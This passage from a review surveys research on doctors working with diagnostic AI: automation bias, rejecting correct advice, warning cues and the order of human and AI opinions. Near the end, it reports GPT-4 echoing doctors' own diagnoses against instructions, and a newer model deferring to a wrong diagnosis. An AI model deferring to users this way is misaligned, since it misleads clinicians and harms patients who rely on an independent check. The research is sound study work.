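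One set of experiments in the review kept the AI's accuracy at 73% across three tasks, including identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right about 81% of bird photographs alone and 90% with the AI. They were right about 55% of hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The simple model gives this some support. If errors were independent, q was about 0.86 for the birds and 0.60 for the reviews, so people judging the reviews were less accurate than the AI and also chose less well than they did with the birds.

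This is bad news for family doctors, who have the most to learn from the AI's answer.

Showing people an explanation, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference on average, but the kind of task did. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions with a fixed set of options (−0.27). They seemed to do better when creating text or images (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Naming a disease is mostly a decision, but the AI may be more useful for writing a list of questions to ask the patient, which is closer to creation.

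The average combines very different experiments, on doctors, students and people paid small sums online. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also points out that most of the experiments predate today's strongest LLMs and often used simple classifiers. The figures are therefore better as a summary of those experiments than as a prediction of what a neurologist will achieve with a current model.

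People may also do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers and found that most gave participants little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. Results were somewhat better in studies that told participants whether their answers had been right. The effect was positive in studies that combined this feedback with explanations from the AI, and negative in studies that gave explanations without feedback. The studies also differed in other ways, so the reanalysis cannot show that feedback caused the improvement.

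In neurology, this kind of feedback comes slowly. A family doctor who refers a patient may wait months to hear the diagnosis, or never hear it.

#### Two medical comparisons

The trial that made many doctors aware of the problem is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

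Markers scored each answer on whether it gave plausible diseases, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps, so the scores are not shares of correct diagnoses. An LLM that always writes a full answer probably does well on such a scale. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own, and many had hardly used it before. Only one of the 50 doctors was a family doctor. Still, newer models have not removed the gap. In the kidney trial, doctors with GPT-5 gained far more than Goh's doctors did but still fell well short of GPT-5 alone.

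Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, found the same order with rare diseases from all branches of medicine. The RareLens system gives each case to several LLMs and is trained on past cases to weigh their answers. Twenty-three doctors from ten hospitals assessed cases on their own and then saw its output. Of the 1,287 test cases, 371 were rare diseases. A rare case counted as a success only if every step was right, from suspecting a rare disease at the first visit through diagnosis and treatment to predicting the likely outcome.

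| | Doctors alone | Doctors with RareLens | RareLens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected a rare disease at the first visit | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
| Right up to the first diagnosis | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |
| Right at every step | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The doctors made large gains and raised few additional false alarms. At the first step, seeing the output led them to correct 49.8% of their wrong answers and change 7.3% of their right answers to wrong ones. RareLens must also have got some of the uncorrected cases wrong, but the results at that step suggest that the doctors also rejected a good deal of correct advice. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors distrusted the software or clung to the first impressions they had already committed to, but the study didn't test either explanation.

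Rare diseases made up 29% of the test cases but affect roughly 4% to 6% of the population. In an ordinary practice, a larger share of the alerts would be false, so a doctor's reluctance to follow them might do less harm than it did in the test.

### Is complementarity the right aim?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, set out the case against treating complementarity as the goal. They argue that it lacks a proper theory, because nobody has adequately explained how to combine two judgements into one. They also argue that it can't guide a doctor during diagnosis, because measuring it requires the correct diagnosis, and a doctor who already had that wouldn't need the AI.

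A more practical objection is that complementarity only compares the pair with the doctor and the tool working alone. A doctor who is right in 20% of cases and a tool that is right in 25% are complementary if they are right in 30% together, but they would still be wrong in 70% of cases. The pair can also do better on average while doing worse for some group of patients. And complementarity is impossible with a perfect tool, because the pair cannot improve on it, even though a doctor who passed on its answers would always be right.

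Finally, the definition ignores the size of the gain and the clinician time it takes. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the value of that time from the gain, after each institution decides how much extra accuracy would justify an hour of a clinician's time. The family doctors in Madrid spent about 35 seconds more per consultation and included the right diagnosis in about ten more consultations out of 100. That is roughly six minutes for each additional success. If the polyneuropathy subspecialists had spent one minute per case reading ChatGPT-4o's answer, each extra correct diagnosis would have taken nearly three hours.

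Ferrario and colleagues think researchers should keep measuring complementarity and treat it as evidence. If a clinic's records show that its doctors and their software have repeatedly done better together than either did alone, a patient has some reason to trust the next diagnosis they produce. The patient has more reason if the clinic has also tested the software on similar people, trained its staff and kept checking the results after each update. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity, because developers would then focus on meeting that requirement and neglect the rest.

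This seems right, though it leaves open how much weight each kind of evidence should carry. There is also less reason to insist on complementarity when a patient can't see a neurologist, because her alternative is her family doctor without the AI. If the doctor does better with the AI, she benefits even if the pair does worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that beating the human alone can be a reasonable aim where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

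"AI alone" is a misleading label, because GPT-4's score of 92% in Goh's trial depended on findings that clinicians had already collected.

### What the clinician can add as tools improve

Complementarity shows whether the clinician's own judgement of the diagnosis improves on the tool's, which the accuracy of the pair alone cannot show. The clinician's judgement often does add something when the tool is weak. A better tool is right in more of the cases where the two disagree, so the clinician needs to be more selective about overruling it. This is very hard for a neurologist who has the same information as the tool but interprets it less accurately.

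Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. The AI in their model has access to information such as records and test results. The clinician knows some of this, and also some things the AI can't access, such as what she observed at the bedside. If she treats the AI's opinion as independent of her own when it isn't, and never gets better at using it, a sufficiently good AI eventually does better without her. If she correctly allowed for the information they share, she would always benefit from the AI. The model uses no patient data and relies on simplified assumptions, but it explains why two equally skilled doctors might add very different amounts, depending on how much information each has that the AI lacks.

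A second opinion on the same text can also come from another model. The LLMs in RareLens often gave different answers, and by weighing these the system ranked the correct disease first in 65.5% of 8,567 cases at the first visit, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5, the best single model tested. A neurologist who reads only the referral letter is competing with systems that combine several models in this way.

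The brain tumour study fits this account, because the AI had an expert's report that the trainees had not seen. Assuming independent errors, the trainees' q was about 0.69, compared with 0.53 for the general neurologists, who had read the same summaries as ChatGPT-4o. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the extra information caused the difference in q.

In an ordinary clinic, the clinician has information that the AI lacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool reads the notes of 100 people with numb feet and is right about 90 of them. Six of its ten errors come from notes that record the ankle reflexes as present when they are absent. A neurologist who reads only those notes will also think the reflexes are present. If she examines the patients, she might catch five of those six errors. If she also overrules the tool in two cases where it was right, the pair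 is right about 93 patients. If she wrongly overrules it in six, the pair is right about 89, one fewer than the tool alone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described this problem in 1954. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, people also see exceptions where there are none. A doctor who says "She doesn't look like a patient with polyneuropathy" may have noticed something that nobody wrote down, or may only be attached to a first idea. A missing ankle reflex is a better reason to overrule the tool, because a colleague can test it again.

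After finding that the woman's reflexes are missing on both sides, the family doctor can type this into the tool, which will then probably put polyneuropathy near the top of its list. A study that scored the tool on the corrected note would credit the AI with that answer, even though it depended on the doctor's finding.

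## How clinicians respond when the AI is wrong

A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that gets worse as the day goes on. A blood test has found antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggests amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), in which the nerve cells that control movement die, and cites as support an electromyogram that appears nowhere in the case.

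Researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, led by Ihsan Qazi, planted an error in the AI's suggested diagnosis for a fictional patient, as part of a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes the case. A doctor who accepted the suggestion would tell a patient with a treatable disease that she had an incurable one, and she would go without treatment for a condition that can weaken her breathing muscles.

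All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, ordinary reference sources or neither. Half of the doctors received suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the answers on the diseases listed, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

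The doctors given correct suggestions averaged 84.9% and those given flawed ones 73.3%, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by about 29 percentage points in the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably larger among doctors who read a flawed suggestion.

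Some of that loss may have come from not having good advice, because the comparison group had correct suggestions for the same three cases and no group worked without AI. Bihorac points out that the trial also can't show how much the training helped, because everyone took the course.

An older American study did measure accuracy without AI, though in lung and heart disease. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases and chest X-rays of patients with sudden respiratory failure. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate on their own. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

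A biased prediction therefore did about four times as much harm as an ordinary prediction did good. These figures suggest that clinicians would be better off without software that gives biased predictions in more than about 20% of cases.

Wrong output can also harm real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading a quarter of the time, and in 10% of cases the error led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

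### Why a gap in knowledge hides the error

A neurologist would doubt the ALS suggestion at once, because ALS rarely makes the eyelids droop and the antibodies are strong evidence of myasthenia. A family doctor who knows neither fact could still check the notes for the electromyogram and find that there isn't one.

Any clinician can check the AI's claims against the notes without knowing neurology. But this only catches invented findings. In the polyneuropathy cases, ChatGPT-4o overlooked real findings more often than it invented false ones, and omissions are harder to spot without knowing the disease.

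Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where the crew had instruments they could read for themselves. The term implies that the user has evidence against the automated advice, so it fits a neurologist who accepts an AI's diagnosis of ALS despite seeing drooping eyelids, which she knows are evidence against it. It fits less well for a family doctor who sees the same eyelids but doesn't know what they indicate. If the tool is usually right, it is reasonable for her to follow it, although her patient is just as badly off when it is wrong. Advice to think critically about AI won't help her much, because she would still not know that drooping eyelids are evidence against ALS.

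The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to the AI more when its answer is harder to check.

The clearest figures by level of experience come from breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed the grades suggested to them came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right grade.

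| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the software got right would have concluded that experience made little difference.

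The radiologists' accuracy would probably fall less in practice, because the system's error rate of 12 in 40 was high and they had been led to trust it. The difference between the groups is more relevant to neurology than the size of the fall, but it concerns experience of one task. A family doctor with 30 years in practice may have seen myasthenia once, so years since qualifying are a poor guide to whether she would catch the error in the Lahore case. The Lahore trial, with 22 doctors in each group, was too small to test this well, and neither it nor the mammogram study compared family doctors with neurologists on the same wrong advice.

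### Warning the doctor about a particular answer

The Lahore group has since tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The group gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors, this time for all the doctors. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and the second showed an accuracy rating and a traffic light for the specific case, based on the average of three LLMs from different model families.

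The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). In the first trial, the doctors given flawed suggestions scored 11.6 points lower than the others, so a gain of this size could offset much of the harm. But the trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the true gain may be very small. The doctors also saw both cues together, so it is unclear from this trial whether the traffic light would have worked by itself.

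The planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would be in a clinic. The information that contradicted them was presumably in the case, as the antibodies were in the myasthenia case, so three other LLMs given the same case would have a good chance of detecting the error. With the woman whose family doctor recorded her missing ankle reflexes as present, all the LLMs would be given the same false note, so they would be unlikely to detect the error and the light would probably be green.

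The light can also turn red when the diagnosis is correct. A doctor who has never heard of the disease then has little reason to keep that diagnosis.

### Whether explanations help

In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, showing clinicians how the AI reached its answer did not clearly help them catch more of its errors, though many people expect it to. Half of the clinicians saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI, as well as its predictions. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points with the biased model, compared with 11.3 for clinicians who saw only the predictions, a difference that chance could easily explain. Highlighting shows which part of a scan influenced the software, but a doctor still has to know what disease would look like there.

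A small study closer to neurology also found little benefit from highlighting the parts of an image behind an AI's prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and the highlighting. The gain from adding the highlighting was not statistically significant.

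LLMs can produce written explanations for their diagnoses, which a doctor can compare with what she knows. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diseases with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

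| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors recognise when the AI is wrong. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice in 30.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the benefit must have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it had to reason step by step.

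Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's answer was correct. It had no significant advantage when they included only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms or wrong in all three, but that analysis leaves out the cases where the form of the answer could have mattered most. GPT-4 gave only four wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and seven wrong first choices in its lists, so the figures for wrong advice are based on very few cases.

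Even so, 80.0% is high enough to be a concern, because an LLM usually gives a ranked list when a doctor asks for a differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop thinking of other diseases because the five listed look like a complete set. Lists improved the answers of the family doctors in Madrid, but those doctors could submit three diagnoses, while the radiologists had to choose one. A list is probably safer for deciding which tests to order than for settling on a diagnosis.

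Later evidence on explanations suggests the opposite. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations shown before people had formed their own view increased their reliance on the AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* suggests why the effect might depend on the reader. An experienced doctor uses the explanation to check her own thinking, while a less experienced one is more likely to adopt it.

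This would explain why Spitzer's radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, could benefit from reasoning that might mislead a family doctor. Suppose the AI had written that the woman with myasthenia had ALS "because her swallowing is affected and the electromyogram shows widespread nerve damage". A neurologist would notice that this leaves out her eyelids and the antibodies, but a family doctor may see only a clear argument backed by a test result.

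### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors also err by relying too little on AI, and in some studies this does more harm than relying on it too much. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, studied how 125 people looked for bleeding on CT scans of the head. Each person reviewed the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's verdict, and once with the verdict plus annotations on the scan. According to Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, 50 participants were radiologists and the other 75 were trainees or doctors from other fields. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

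Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, and they tended to reject correct advice when they were unsure. The annotations made them less likely to reject it, especially in difficult cases where there was a bleed.

Readers' odds of giving a right answer were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated AI advice as without AI. For example, if unaided readers were right in 80% of cases, such advice would raise their accuracy to 88%. The comparison covers only cases in which the AI was right, so part of the gain came from giving readers the correct answer. The annotations did not save significant time.

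These results are compatible with the mammogram study, because when an AI is usually right, doctors have many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. In a hypothetical example, a doctor reads 100 head scans with an AI that is right on 80 of them. She accepts 30% of its wrong verdicts and rejects only 10% of its correct ones, but the rejections lead to eight wrong diagnoses and the acceptances to six.

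Suppose a course on the dangers of AI makes her more suspicious of every verdict, and she now rejects 20% of the correct ones and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. She wrongly rejects 16 verdicts and wrongly accepts four, making 20 errors instead of 14. General suspicion helps only if the AI is wrong often enough. Otherwise, she needs a way to tell which verdicts to doubt, which the Lahore traffic light was meant to provide.

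Clinicians in other specialties also often reject AI advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals did tasks including reading knee MRIs, heart tracings and spinal X-rays. AI advice improved their accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was the more common problem. Campagner and colleagues analysed the same kinds of task, and the two papers probably share some data, so they should not count as separate confirmations. In both, doctors gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

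### A lung clot detector in daily use

The experiments lasted hours or weeks, but doctors who use a tool for years may come to treat it differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large American health system introduced the software at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The study tracked 117,063 scans and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area marked.

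In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then stabilised. When the software found no clot, they disagreed in 2–3% of cases throughout.

The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists learned from later tests, which could show them which flagged patients really had clots. Some may have learned to see small clots that they used to miss. It could equally mean that they checked the alerts less carefully after many had turned out to be right. The software's display also improved during the study, which may have made its findings easier to confirm.

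To tell these apart, we would need to know how many of the alerts were false. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which similar software had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a clot. Software with those figures would correctly flag 88 of them and raise 126 false alarms, so about 59% of its alerts would be wrong. Radiologists who rejected only 12% of alerts would be accepting many false alarms. If the specificity were 99%, only nine of the 97 alerts would be false. A rejection rate of 12% would then be about right, and the 30% rejected in the first year would have included many real clots.

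The study can't settle this, because it took the diagnoses from the radiologists' own reports. Patients' death rates at 30 days, 90 days and a year were roughly the same before and after the AI was introduced. This is somewhat reassuring, but most people who have this scan do not have a clot, so a moderate rise in wrong diagnoses might not change the overall death rate.

Follow-up scans are not much more help. Only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Where the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot that the software did not find, both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans. Either the radiologist had been wrong the first time, or treatment had dissolved the clot.

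Individual radiologists differed widely from the average. Some rejected half of the software's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them, with no clear relationship to experience. The researchers could also see how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert to view it. Radiologists who viewed about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of the positive findings. Those who viewed the fewest (8%) and those who viewed the most (45%) both accepted 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think that those who viewed the fewest were bypassing the software, while those who viewed the most were checking it closely. If so, a hospital that monitors only rejection rates could not tell these two groups apart.

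A hospital could find out more by having independent experts reread a sample of each year's flagged scans without seeing the software's result or the original report. If the radiologists had learned, they would be rejecting fewer real clots but about as many false alarms as before, whereas if they had become complacent, they would be accepting more false alarms.

These radiologists at least had the chance to learn, since each read about ten such scans a month on average, up from about five. A family doctor may diagnose myasthenia gravis once in her career, so she can't learn from her own patients how often the tool is wrong about it.

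## Who gives an opinion first and how the work is divided

A family doctor can decide when to look at an AI tool's advice and what information to give it first, even for a disease she will see only once. Researchers have compared several such arrangements, though mostly outside neurology and mostly with written cases.

### Five arrangements for one patient

In the earlier example of the woman with the numb right foot, her doctor suspects a slipped disc, has tested only the right leg and hasn't asked about chemotherapy.

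If the clinician goes first, she takes the history, examines the foot and diagnoses a slipped disc. She then types in her findings, perhaps with her diagnosis, and reads the AI's answer. She can change her mind, but by then the patient may have gone home with a request for an MRI scan of her back.

If the AI gives its opinion first, the doctor types in the findings before she has decided what they mean. If the AI's list includes polyneuropathy, she can test the patient's other foot while the patient is still in the room. But a list based on findings from only one foot will probably start with a trapped nerve, and she may not consider other causes.

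The doctor and the AI can also work independently. The doctor writes down her diagnosis, such as a slipped disc, where the AI can't see it, gives the AI only the findings, and then compares the two answers. A disagreement gives her a reason to look again, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both answers relied on the same incomplete examination.

An AI that runs throughout the consultation follows the conversation and prompts the doctor. When the patient says that her numbness has lasted five months, an on-screen prompt might suggest asking about cancer drugs and testing both ankle reflexes, but the doctor still has to test the reflexes properly.

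Finally, the AI can take the history itself. The woman answers its questions at home a few days before her appointment, and the doctor receives a summary, sometimes with possible diagnoses. Her chemotherapy is more likely to come up this way, but the AI writes the summary before anyone has tested her ankle reflexes.

### AI first against AI second

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) compared two of these orders in a randomised trial. The 70 American doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. Of the 70, 39 were still in training and all but two worked in internal medicine. The cases and marking scheme came from the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, so the percentages are again marks for reasoning, not shares of correct diagnoses.

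In Goh's trial, access to GPT-4 had hardly helped. This time the researchers instructed GPT-4 to work as a colleague by analysing the case, comparing its view with the doctor's, and criticising both. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted the case into the tool at the start. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary sources such as Google or PubMed. They then pasted in the case with their answers, which they could revise after reading the reply.

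Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards. The difference was not significant, but its uncertainty range runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first, so seeing the AI's opinion first could still give a useful advantage. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, who averaged 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the doctors who used it.

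The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% came from the AI-second doctors' first answers. These doctors may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, as perhaps happened in the kidney trial. However, doctors without AI in Goh's trial scored a median of 74% on the same cases, so reduced effort probably explains little of the gain.

The AI-first group did significantly better than the AI-second group on one measure, scoring 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts of the answer that a doctor acts on. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and the true difference could be as small as one point. The AI-second doctors also improved on these parts after reading the AI's opinion. Their scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

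AI-second doctors took eleven and a half minutes per case, about a minute longer than AI-first doctors, though this difference could be due to chance. The order also affected how much the doctors discussed the case with the AI. A third of the AI-second doctors typed nothing beyond the required input, compared with 11% of the AI-first doctors. All the AI-second doctors who typed nothing more still changed at least one answer.

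Everett and colleagues point out that the written cases already contained the history, the examination and the blood tests. Doctors therefore could not examine the patient further, for example by testing a second foot, whether they or the AI gave an opinion first.

### When the AI has seen the doctor's list

Everett and colleagues explicitly told GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but the researcher running the sessions noticed that its analysis often resembled what the doctor had just typed. To find out whether GPT-4 had followed this instruction, the team sampled 29 cases from each group, matched by case, and compared the AI's diagnoses with the ones doctors had given unaided.

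The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. The AI also suggested all of the doctor's next steps in 52% of cases when it had seen them, and in 24% when it had not.

Suppose the woman's doctor enters "slipped disc, sciatica, trapped nerve at the knee" with her findings, and the AI includes all three in its five suggestions. This match is very weak evidence that the doctor is right, because a complete match was about 14 times as common when the AI had read the doctor's list as when it hadn't. It will probably reassure her anyway. The doctor asked the AI to find diseases she hadn't thought of, and the match leaves only two places for them.

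This exploratory analysis of 58 cases did not measure whether the AI's advice got worse. Some of the repeated diagnoses may have been correct, and the doctors' scores still rose. GPT-4 is an old model, but the newer GPT-5.4 has the same weakness in at least one neurological task. Its accuracy on brain scans fell by more than half when it was given a wrong diagnosis. Everett and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes partly from training on people's ratings of a model's answers, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

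In this trial's AI-second arrangement, doctors committed to a diagnosis before reading the AI's answer and also told the AI what their diagnosis was. A doctor can do the first without the second. Bihorac suggests that a hospital buying a diagnostic tool should ask for a demonstration in which the doctor and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's, and then watch what happens when they disagree.

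Leaving out the diagnosis doesn't make the AI's opinion fully independent, because a note about back pain and one numb foot still suggests a slipped disc.

### Does it help to write down a diagnosis first?

In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode recommends that clinicians form their own assessment before they consult AI. According to Bihorac, he also asks developers to build that opportunity into their software. The advice is intuitive, because a doctor who first sees ALS on the screen may interpret everything to fit that diagnosis. If the doctor has already written "myasthenia gravis", the disagreement should come as a surprise.

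Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the idea with heart sounds. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw the AI's answer first.

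Over the whole experiment, participants who recorded their own judgement first were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI first. Because there were only two possible answers, this means they still chose the AI's answer 48% of the time. The gap between the groups could be due to chance, since each had 24 people and accuracy varied widely between them, but it gives no sign that judging first protected participants from the AI's errors.

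Participants' recorded first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, and once the AI began to fail they were more accurate than the final answers. Participants had often given up a correct answer. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they believed the 96% and blamed themselves for the disagreements. Only six of the 48 reported on their own that the AI had become less reliable.

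A tool that is always wrong is an extreme test, and the participants had no patient to examine or other results to consult. A family doctor who can go back and test a reflex has a better way to settle a disagreement with the tool than replaying a recording. But a doctor who doubts her own knowledge of neurology may be even quicker than the participants to assume that she is wrong.

#### Advice afterwards or from the start

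*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice shown after the doctor's own diagnosis (serial use) with advice shown from the start (concurrent use). The system, PULSE, combines an LLM with searches of the medical literature. The doctors diagnosed 82 difficult cases of hormone disease from written reports. The table shows how often their first diagnosis was correct. PULSE alone was right in 57.3% of cases.

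| | Without AI, average | Serial use, range | Concurrent use, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior specialists | 34.6% | 47.6–56.1% | 45.1–59.8% |
| Residents (doctors in training) | 23.4% | not tested | 48.8–62.2% |

Accuracy was similar whether doctors used PULSE serially or concurrently, but the serial users' final answers generally agreed with PULSE's more closely. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 for serial users. Among concurrent users, they ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 for specialists and from 0.39 to 0.75 for residents. Concurrent users did better than PULSE on more cases than serial users did, but they also did worse than PULSE on more cases.

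This is the opposite of what many people would expect, since the serial users had worked out their own diagnosis first. One possible explanation is that a doctor who has finished a case can only keep her answer or switch, whereas a doctor who reads the advice along with the case can still use it to look for other evidence. The comparison is weak, though, because five specialists worked serially while three other specialists and three residents worked concurrently, so differences between the people may explain the result. The residents' gain also depends on a comparison with other residents who worked without AI.

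An assistant that runs throughout a consultation is a form of concurrent use. The strongest evidence on concurrent use by family doctors is still the Madrid trial, which used simulated patients. Results from real clinics have been less encouraging. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of a generative AI tool for frontline clinicians. The tool improved clinicians' decisions and notes but did not significantly change their patients' short-term outcomes.

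#### How far to follow Brode's advice

None of these studies found that clinicians became more accurate by going first, and the results of Everett and colleagues slightly favor having the AI go first. The *Nature Medicine* study of August 2026 gives Brode some support, because explanations increased clinicians' reliance on the AI when shown before the clinicians had formed a view. Apart from any effect on accuracy, a written first answer is needed to tell afterwards whether the AI corrected the doctor or misled her. Schlicker and colleagues could see the damage in their experiment only because they had those first answers.

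Brode's advice makes most sense for a clinician whose first assessment contains real information. The woman's doctor has never heard of chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy, so her first diagnosis, such as a slipped disc, is almost certain to be wrong, and writing it down won't help her recognise the right one. The doctor would gain more by first writing down her findings, including what she has not tested, such as the left foot.

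### Giving the clinician and the AI separate tasks

If a joint decision is often no better than the AI's alone, the clinician and the AI could stop making every decision jointly. Epocrates reports a strong version of this argument from four authors, who think AI alone may soon give better care in five basic cognitive tasks than doctors working alone or with an AI they control. They expect AI to work without a clinician in some parts of care by 2030. Two of the four have commercial positions in autonomous care, one as chief executive of an AI clinic company. There is still no way to pay for care that no clinician has delivered, and liability rules are written for care that a human supervises.

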